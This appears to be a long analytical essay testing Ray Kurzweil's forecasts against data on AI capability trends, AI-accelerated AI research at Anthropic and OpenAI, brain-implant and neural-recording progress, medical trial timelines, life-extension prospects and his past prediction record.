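Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year from August 2025.

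This growth is linear, but a critic of Kurzweil can't infer from it that AI is not improving exponentially, because the points have no natural size. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the scale works like decibels, where a sound that gains three decibels every year doubles in power every year.

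Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year are then 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's fit since 2023. The same progress is linear in points and exponential in hours. One could also rescale the index to show progress slowing down, without changing how it ranks the models. Linear growth in the index is therefore no evidence for or against exponential progress.

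A change in the slope is more informative because it shows that recent models have improved faster or slower than earlier ones on the same scale. But a one-point gain near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain near the bottom.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If Kurzweil's law holds for AI, models should make AI research faster. Exponential growth in capability doesn't prove that they do, because companies have also spent more every year on chips and staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and additional computing for the rest. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate but computing stopped growing, they would double about every 285 days.

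Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. It can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100 per cent. If the rise continued in a straight line, the share would reach about 51 per cent by February 2027, and if it followed an S-curve, over 90 per cent. Neither projection measures how much faster the research goes, since people may hand over the easiest parts first and still limit the pace of the rest.

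#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident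 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's assessment replaces the August finding as the best available estimate.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, because training compute is only one input.

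Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends that decision but accepts that it makes METR's work harder to verify.

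Staff reports are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them up to twelve times as productive. If the whole company had sped up that much, METR should have found far more than a doubling. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

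#### Evidence from actual research work

OpenAI has published more detail about ordinary use. Its coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

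From these data and a similar chart by Google, Naam calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting index scores into METR's units gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each, so by itself it would only push back the forecast dates. Naam also finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026, which is more damaging to the forecasts. OpenAI cautions that staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If the new tasks are harder, success rates understate the progress.

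METR has also compared what people and AI can achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 2,500 dollars' worth of work for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to 10,000 dollars per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. In this contest, AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements, costing up to about 3,300 dollars with the best model.

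#### From faster research to an explosion

A feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to sustain an explosion. If AI doubles the pace of research once and the pace then stays there, growth becomes a steeper exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if better models keep raising the pace, which corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the equations behind Kurzweil's law. One doubling at one company is consistent with either kind of growth. A second doubling, caused by AI rather than extra spending, would be much stronger evidence that growth is faster than exponential. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

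Even then, growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a minimum time for each round of improvement could prevent this. Training a model, testing it and building a chip factory all take some minimum time, so growth could speed up for a while without following the hyperbola all the way to infinity.

### The 2029 forecast and the merger

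These series support 2029 more than any other date in Kurzweil's forecast. If the trends continue, the 50 per cent horizon for software tasks will reach one working year between late 2027 and early 2030. Changing the starting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 hours would delay those dates by only four to eight months. Kurzweil chose 2029 in 1999, when no AI could do such work. But a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, and human-level intelligence includes the kind of judgement on which METR found models weakest. A horizon for software tasks doesn't show when models will match humans at that kind of judgement.

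These measurements provide much less evidence about Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, because the systems METR and Epoch test are separate from the people who use them. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several technology executives, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun. An AI that did a year of programming in an afternoon would support Vinge's forecast, and perhaps Good's, but METR would record the same time horizon whether or not anyone ever connected it to a brain.

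## Brain implants and lifespan: the technologies the merger needs

However capable AI becomes, nobody can merge with it until someone builds the connection. The connection Kurzweil forecasts must read signals from very many neurons and send signals back, reach those neurons without surgery, be safe enough for healthy people, and exist by the 2030s. According to The American Scholar, Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that billions of nanobots from the bloodstream will install electrodes in the brain, and that human thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s.

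Neural recording, unlike nanobots, has a history of progress to extrapolate from. It offers the most direct test of the forecast, because a computer can't combine its processing with that of neurons it has no contact with.

### How fast neural recording has grown

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can pick up. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted how many individual neurons researchers had recorded simultaneously in 56 studies from about five decades. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) recounts that the highest counts grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. The record at the time was about 500 neurons, according to Caltech. Kording remarked that people are happy with Moore's law, but "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's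 law die", because the doubling is so slow.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Reaching that number from 500 takes 27.4 doublings, which at 7.4 years each would take 202 years, until 2213. That is seven or eight human generations, so this trend supports the objection from pace almost literally. By 2045 the trend reaches only about 12,000 neurons, or one in every seven million.

Growth has probably been faster since 2011. Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the actual number of electrodes as several thousand. If that means 5,000, the count grew tenfold in 14 years, doubling about every 4.2 years.

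The xcorr blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) refitted sixty years of data with a single exponential and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A double exponential, the shape Kurzweil prefers for computing, fitted better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. But the post's regression gives more weight to large counts, and therefore to recent years, than a straight line through the logarithms does. The same choice affected the curves for METR's time horizons. Stevenson redid the analysis under other assumptions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, while his lab's web page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven. The evidence favours some acceleration but doesn't establish how much.

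Microscopes have advanced faster than electrodes. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a molecule that glows when they are active, so a camera can follow many at once. Researchers have imaged about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, and xcorr estimates that the number they can image doubles in a little under two years. That estimate is rough, because xcorr had to fix one of the model's parameters by hand to make it converge.

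Imaging is also slow. The million-neuron recordings took two pictures per second, too few to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues account for this by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of readings per second, which they cap at 200. A million neurons read twice per second give 2 million readings per second, and five thousand neurons read 200 times per second give 1 million, so the microscope's lead shrinks from 200-fold to twofold.

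The table extends these trends to the whole human brain. The starting count of 150 neurons for people is generous, since most human recordings capture fewer.

| Recording | Starting count | Doubling time | Neurons in 2045 | All 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, mostly animals | 500 in 2011 | 7.4 years | 12,000 | 2213 |
| Electrodes, animals | 5,000 in 2025 | 3.6 years | 240,000 | 2112 |
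| Imaging, mice | 1 million in 2024 | 2 years | 1.4 billion | 2057 |
| Electrodes, people | 150 in 2025 | 7.4 years | 1,000 | 2240 |
| Electrodes, people | 150 in 2025 | 3.6 years | 7,000 | 2130 |

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it would on the double exponential, electrodes would reach more neurons than the second row shows. xcorr's fit then gives about a million by 2045, or one in 86,000 of the brain's neurons. Imaging comes closest to Kurzweil's date, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unusable in people at present, for ethical reasons and because it depends on genetic tools developed for animals.

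Researchers have yet to record a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2022) extrapolated that this might take 20 to 100 years. Even the early end of that range is 2042, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

Kurzweil could reply that these trends describe wires and microscopes, and that nanobots will start a new curve. But Stevenson and Kording's series runs from single electrodes in the 1950s to arrays with many electrodes, so its average doubling time of seven years includes the gains from new inventions. Nanobots would have to be a far larger leap than any of those inventions. Physics may allow such a leap. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that advanced electrode arrays might someday record from most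 neurons in the cortex. However, wires displace tissue and strong light damages it, so methods that work for thousands of neurons may not work for billions.

#### Does a merger need every neuron?

Kurzweil could better reply that a useful connection may need only a small sample of neurons. Neurons in the same region tend to vary together. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment on monkeys in which a computer predicted the animals' choices almost as well from one combined signal as from all the recorded neurons. In people, recordings from 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex revealed the structure of words before the speakers said them.

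This makes the whole-brain projection too strict a test of the merger, but it is unclear how widely the argument applies. A few signals may suffice for choosing between a few options because there is so little to tell apart. Urai and colleagues also cite evidence that activity in the visual cortex is more varied. Kurzweil wants the machine to take part in all thinking, including personal memories.

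If one per cent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is enough, reaching that number from 150 neurons requires twenty doublings. A doubling every 3.6 years would get there in about 2097, and a doubling every 7.4 years in about 2173. Getting there by 2040 would require a doubling every nine months.

### Writing to the brain

Stevenson's law covers only reading from neurons, but a merged mind also has to receive the computer's output. In animals, researchers can write to chosen neurons by giving them light-sensitive proteins and shining light on them, a technique called optogenetics. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* describes a new probe that can use light to influence thousands of neurons while recording at 960 sites. Zanichelli and colleagues do not consider optogenetics viable in the living human brain, since doctors would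 have to safely deliver both the genes for these proteins and the light.

Doctors can already write to human brains more crudely. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* describes early visual prostheses that sent current through a grid of electrodes on the visual cortex and helped blind people learn to recognise simple objects. Kurzweil points to implants that partly take over the work of the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. In 2018 an American team improved epilepsy patients' scores on memory tests by roughly a third by stimulating the hippocampus with patterns modelled on the patients' own brain activity. This is two-way contact, but each electrode affects many neurons at once, and the patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

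Sam Kean, reviewing for The American Scholar, also objects that AI programs process information so differently from brains that a direct link might produce only "an incoherent jumble". He cites IBM's Watson, which answered a quiz question about the European Parliament correctly but had "universal suffrage" as its third guess. But brains and programs don't need to work alike if they can learn a common code. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a few electrodes in the inner ear, although the signals are nothing like natural hearing. These users are learning to hear again, though, and nobody knows whether an adult could learn to use a stream of finished thoughts from a computer.

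### Human implants in late 2026

The best-known human implants come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the cortex. Software turns the activity of neurons that control movement into commands for a computer, so people with paralysis can move a cursor by thinking about it.

Newsmax's *Musk* (2025), a Reuters report, gives 12 recipients of Neuralink's implant by September 2025. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives 21 by late January 2026, and in November 2026 the company claimed a total of more than 30. If the total was just over 30, Neuralink added nine people in less than five months and about nine more in the next ten. The programme is growing, but these figures don't show exponential growth. Musk had announced high-volume production for 2026.

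According to company figures reported by Tesla Mag, several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second when controlling a cursor, and one exceeded 10. This measure combines speed and accuracy, and an able-bodied person using a mouse also scores 8 to 10. Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a large gain for someone who can't move. A healthy person would need brain surgery to do about as well as they already do with a mouse, and people can already speak at roughly 150 words a minute.

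A faster implant might not help a healthy user much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argued in 2024 that human thought and deliberate action run at only about 10 bits per second, far slower than the senses take in data. If they are right, the brain is the bottleneck rather than the implant. Kurzweil can answer that this is why he wants artificial neurons to do most of the thinking. But the biological part would then follow only a brief summary of what the machine part did, much like someone reading an AI's answer on a screen.

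Neuralink's setbacks have been ordinary for a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected its first application for human trials in 2022. Some threads in its first patient pulled out of the brain after the operation in 2024, and engineers had to change the software to restore performance. Neuralink reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious harm from the device.

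In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a pivotal trial, meant to provide the main evidence for approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company calls it the first such trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. The device remains experimental, and Neuralink has not announced how long the trial will last.

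Three other companies have also tested implants in people:

- Synchron threads a stent with 16 electrodes through a vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people had received one by 2024. It avoids opening the skull, but it picks up the combined activity of many neurons, not single ones.
- Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. In April 2025 the FDA cleared it for use of up to 30 days, mainly to map the brain around surgery.
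- Paradromics inserts 421 electrodes into the cortex. Surgeons first placed its device in a person for a few minutes in 2025, and the FDA approved a long-term trial that November.

Of these implants, Synchron's stent is closest to Kurzweil's idea because it reaches the brain through the blood vessels, but it also has the fewest electrodes.

Neuralink has patented a different design. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that are grown outside the body and placed on the surface of the cortex, where they extend their own connections into it. A camera or electrodes would record the new neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. This could avoid pushing thousands of wires through tissue, and only the transplanted cells would contain the light-sensitive proteins. But a patent does not require a working human device. Two of the named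 inventors founded another company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old.

### Nanobots and devices that need no surgery

Space in the brain's blood vessels is not the main problem for Kurzweil's nanobots. One robot the size of a red blood cell for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would add up to about 8 millilitres, which is a large but not impossible amount of foreign material in vessels that hold very roughly 50 millilitres of blood.

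Power is a harder problem. If each robot used a billionth of a watt, together they would give off 86 watts, more than four times what the brain uses. To keep the total to one watt, each would have to detect spikes, transmit them and stimulate its neuron on about twelve trillionths of a watt. With fewer robots, each could use proportionally more power, which is another reason it matters how many neurons a merger needs.

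The closest experiment so far comes from Deblina Sarkar's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reported in 2025 that it had attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier and settled in an area of inflammation, where the team used infrared light from outside the head to make the devices stimulate nearby neurons. So a device can reach a living brain through the blood and stimulate it without surgery. But Sarkar's devices went only to inflamed tissue, and they did not read individual neurons or send anything out. They also could not steer themselves, which Kurzweil's nanobots would need to do to spread across a healthy cortex.

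Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Subsense had not yet begun human trials in 2025. As an adviser, Kurzweil sees the technology more closely than most forecasters do, but he also has an interest in its success.

### How many rounds of trials fit before 2045

Even a working nanobot would have to go through human trials. The table gives the time from early human use to American approval for five earlier technologies. It includes the last one because most of its patients were healthy people who could have kept wearing glasses instead.

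| Technology | Early human use | FDA approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant with several channels | 1978 | 1985 | 7 |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1987 | 1997 | 10 |
| Retinal implant | 2002 | 2013 | 11 |
| Brain stimulator that responds to epileptic seizures | 2004 | 2013 | 9 |
| Laser correction of eyesight | 1988 | 1995 | 7 |

The average is about nine years, so two rounds fit into the nineteen years to 2045. The sample is favourable because it includes only technologies that won approval. Researchers first implanted a Utah array, a small grid of electrodes, in a paralysed person's brain for long-term use in 2004, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe such arrays as cleared for investigational studies. Approval doesn't guarantee lasting support. The maker of the retinal implant stopped producing it around 2019, leaving hundreds of people with devices in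 their eyes that nobody would repair or update.

If the first person receives brain nanobots in 2030, which is optimistic for a technology without a complete animal prototype, and each round of testing takes nine years, patients with a serious illness could get them in 2039. Evidence from these patients might not be enough to approve the nanobots for healthy people, because regulators accept more risk in treating paralysis than in altering a healthy brain. A second round, to show that they are safe enough for healthy people, would end in 2048.

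Kurzweil could fairly object that the rounds may overlap. American doctors can also use an approved device for unapproved purposes, and a wealthy volunteer could travel to a country with looser rules. Any of these might produce a few merged people before 2045. But none of these routes would make the treatment routine in the 2030s, and it would still take several years to learn whether the devices keep working without gradually causing damage.

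### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's hope that today's adults will see the merger and go on living afterwards depends on longer lives, though the merger itself does not. He expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. David Gobel, who founded a charity for ageing research, conceived the idea, and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey named it in 2004. In 2018 Kurzweil predicted that medicine would reach this point between 2028 and 2030, and in The Economist in 2024 he predicted 2029 to 2035. De Grey puts the chance at 50 per cent by 2036, and the geneticist George Church would not be surprised if it happened by 2050.

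Present progress is far below escape velocity, which requires life expectancy to rise by twelve months per calendar year. An American aged 65 could expect to live another 17.2 years in 1990 and another 19.6 in 2019. Medicine and better living conditions therefore added about one month per calendar year.

Death rates show the size of the task in another way. In adults, the yearly risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If progress also lowers the risk at each age by a constant percentage a year, the risk m at age x in year t is

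m = A exp(bx − ct)

Here A is a constant, b is 0.693/8, or 0.087, and c measures progress. A person's age rises by one each year, so their own risk of dying changes in proportion to exp((b − c)t). It stops rising only if c reaches b, with death rates at every age falling by about 8.3 per cent a year. At older ages in rich countries, death rates have typically fallen by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Twenty years of 8.3 per cent declines would cut the risk at each age by 82 per cent.

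Even that would not make anyone immortal. An 80-year-old whose yearly risk of death stayed at 5 per cent would live another twenty years on average.

#### Slowing gains and what they show

Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), they found that gains had slowed overall. They consider it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will live to 100, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

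In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), José Andrade and colleagues instead grouped people by year of birth. Using several forecasting methods for 23 rich countries, they found that life expectancy gains slowed by 37 to 52 per cent for people born between 1939 and 2000, compared with earlier generations. They forecast that people born in any of the years studied will live to less than 100 on average.

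Both results are evidence against reaching escape velocity by continuing the existing trend. They are weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who expects new treatments to break that trend. Past death rates can't show the effect of a drug that nobody has made, and Olshansky's conclusion explicitly allows for one. Andrade and colleagues also trace more than half of the slowdown to deaths before the age of five. Rich countries have already prevented most of those deaths and have little left to gain there, so that part of the slowdown is weak evidence about whether ageing is treatable.

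But the reply only keeps the possibility open and gives no reason to expect it by 2035. Drugs such as rapamycin lengthen the lives of mice, and researchers can confirm this in about three years because mice have short lives. Nobody has shown that a drug slows ageing in people, and confirming it would take much longer. If healthy 60-year-olds started a treatment in 2030, they would be only 75 in 2045. By then doctors could measure whether fewer of them had died, but not whether they would live to 120. A blood test for biological age might give an earlier answer if researchers had first checked it against actual deaths.

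### Can AI shorten the wait?

Kurzweil expects AI to remove much of this delay by simulating biology, so that "by the end of the 2030s" medicine will largely overcome disease and ageing. AI has already sped up the search for drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to find a target in the body for treating a disease that scars the lungs, and a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. Going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small. The project had begun around 2019, and the drug still needed larger trials.

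Those trials take up most of the waiting time. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, calculated that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval, and that fewer than 8 per cent of the drugs that entered trials were approved. If the work before the trials takes another four years, an AI that did it instantly would cut the total by 28 per cent, from 14.5 years to 10.5. To halve the total, it would have to speed up the trials too.

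AI could also help by choosing better drug candidates. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined molecules discovered with AI and found that 21 of 24 had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, a better rate than usual. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Ten is too few to be sure, but so far AI seems better at making safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work. A higher success rate would produce more drugs without shortening any single trial.

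The covid-19 vaccines are better evidence for Kurzweil. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020 and received emergency authorisation nine months later, because governments paid for several stages to run at once and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. Much of the usual ten years is therefore waiting, fundraising and paperwork, which institutions can cut when they want to. The trial could also be short because infections were so common that a difference between vaccine and placebo appeared within months. Trials of brain implants would be harder to shorten, because an implant has to work for decades and its worst failures may take years to show.

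AI can help brain-computer interfaces most through software that extracts more information from the same few neurons. This could make the connection useful long before it reaches a large part of the brain, and it requires no new surgery. Safe contact with more neurons still depends on materials, surgeons and volunteers. A simulation could replace the volunteers only if it predicted how a living brain reacts to a device over many years, and researchers would need years of data from people with implants to check its predictions.

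## The record of Kurzweil's predictions, and what would count as success

Kurzweil expects brain nanobots in the 2030s, although the past pace of neural recording and medical approval suggests a much later date. Accepting his date means trusting his judgement over those trends. He has made dated predictions since the 1980s, and enough of those dates have passed to test that judgement.

### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

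*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that the predictions were only a few years from coming true. Counting these 12 as correct gave him a success rate of 86 per cent.

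Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, so he organised his own. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people made 531 ratings. A second group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, made another 204.

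Armstrong explains his scoring rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. A statement counted as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to their advantage, and ambiguous statements got no benefit of the doubt. He did not penalize trivial statements, so "Computers will get faster" would have scored as true.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52 per cent were rated false and another 15 per cent weakly false. The table compares the results, and the volunteers' percentages are shares of all ratings.

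| Rated by | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

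Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 scored worse than those for 2009, but different raters judged different statements, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole drop. He made his forecast for 2045 in 2005, a horizon of 40 years, which is twice that of the 2019 predictions.

### Why the scores differ so much

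The scores depend partly on how people divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in the same book by October. In one passage he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so the passage counts as half right even though its only ambitious claim was wrong.

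In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found only 7 per cent accurate. This score need not contradict Armstrong's. If each part of a three-part prediction independently had a 42 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. Real predictions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a rater who requires every part to be right will give lower scores than one who rates the parts separately.

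A prediction can also come true only because it is worded loosely enough to predict almost nothing. The science journalist John Rennie, who criticised Kurzweil in IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010 and become part of clothing and the environment. Rennie objects that if smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, they had already disappeared when Kurzweil gave the talk, because some of his audience probably had one in their pocket.

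Kurzweil's main defence is that critics pick out a few failures and ignore his other predictions. He also objects to judging old predictions by today's product categories. When he wrote that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he meant "computers" to include music players, cameras and phones, and the full passage supports him. He adds that he specified decades rather than years. For example, he predicted telephones that translate speech, and popular apps could do this by December 2009.

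The complaint about selection is fair against a blogger who had listed seven apparent failures. It doesn't apply to Armstrong's nine volunteers, who decided how many statements to rate but took them from randomised lists. Armstrong's grace period also answers part of the complaint about dates. If predictions for 2009 could be read as allowing a few more years, so could those for 2029 and 2045, which would make them harder to refute.

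Kurzweil's defence of individual words is less convincing, because he reads two of his predictions in whatever way makes them true. He predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and he counted this as correct because a few such products existed, adding that he had never said they would be common. But he had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he counted that as correct too. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to make up about a quarter of the memory market, and 6 per cent of the rest of the semiconductor market, by 2015.

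A correct prediction supports the law of accelerating returns only if people who didn't believe in the law would have predicted something else. In 1990 Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases, but Rennie points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent accuracy was much better than chance, but nobody had asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things, so there is no baseline.

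### Computing, medicine and society

Armstrong's totals do not separate computing from other subjects, but individual predictions show where Kurzweil did well. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also predicted that neural networks would be widely used in 2019. The best evidence in his favour probably comes from his software predictions. One reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that several of these, such as live captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years, and that nobody could have predicted them just by extending the methods of 1999.

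The same reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology. Carbon nanotube chips, which he had expected by 2019, were still far off. Armstrong's raters were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, and they rated all five false. These statements concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and artificial touch that felt fully convincing. These failures matter more for the merger than the software successes do, because they involve connecting computers to people's senses.

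Kurzweil's predictions about medicine have done worse. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu finds that American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years per year. By 2016 Kurzweil had postponed the date by about eighteen years, to 2029. In 2010 he argued that sequencing the human genome had turned medicine into an information technology, which would now improve exponentially. The cost of reading DNA did fall enormously, but this didn't bring a similar rise in life expectancy.

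Kurzweil's record on society is mixed. He wrongly expected that in 2009 software would do the teaching in schools while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He also expected the American economy to grow without interruption until 2019, but a severe recession began in late 2007. For 2019, the raters gave their highest marks to his predictions that there would still be an underclass and that privacy would still be a political issue despite strong encryption. Other statements were hard to rate. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, had to ask what Kurzweil meant by a remark about employees' own learning.

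Some false predictions may just be early. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. That probably became true for a while in 2020, though because of a pandemic rather than better technology. If his dates are generally ten years early, the merger he forecast for 2045 would come in 2055. If change takes twice as long as he expects, it would come in 2085, since he made the forecast in 2005. Raters could check the predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039 to see which correction fits better.

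### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One prediction has terms that Kurzweil and a critic agreed on in advance. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at 20,000 dollars, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

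1. A committee with one member for each side and a third in the middle chooses three judges, and three people to compete with the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine, then ranks all four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges think it is human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

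Kurzweil and Kapor excluded judges and human candidates whose intelligence had been enhanced by machines, inside or outside the body. This rule allowed for the possibility that some people would have merged with computers by 2029.

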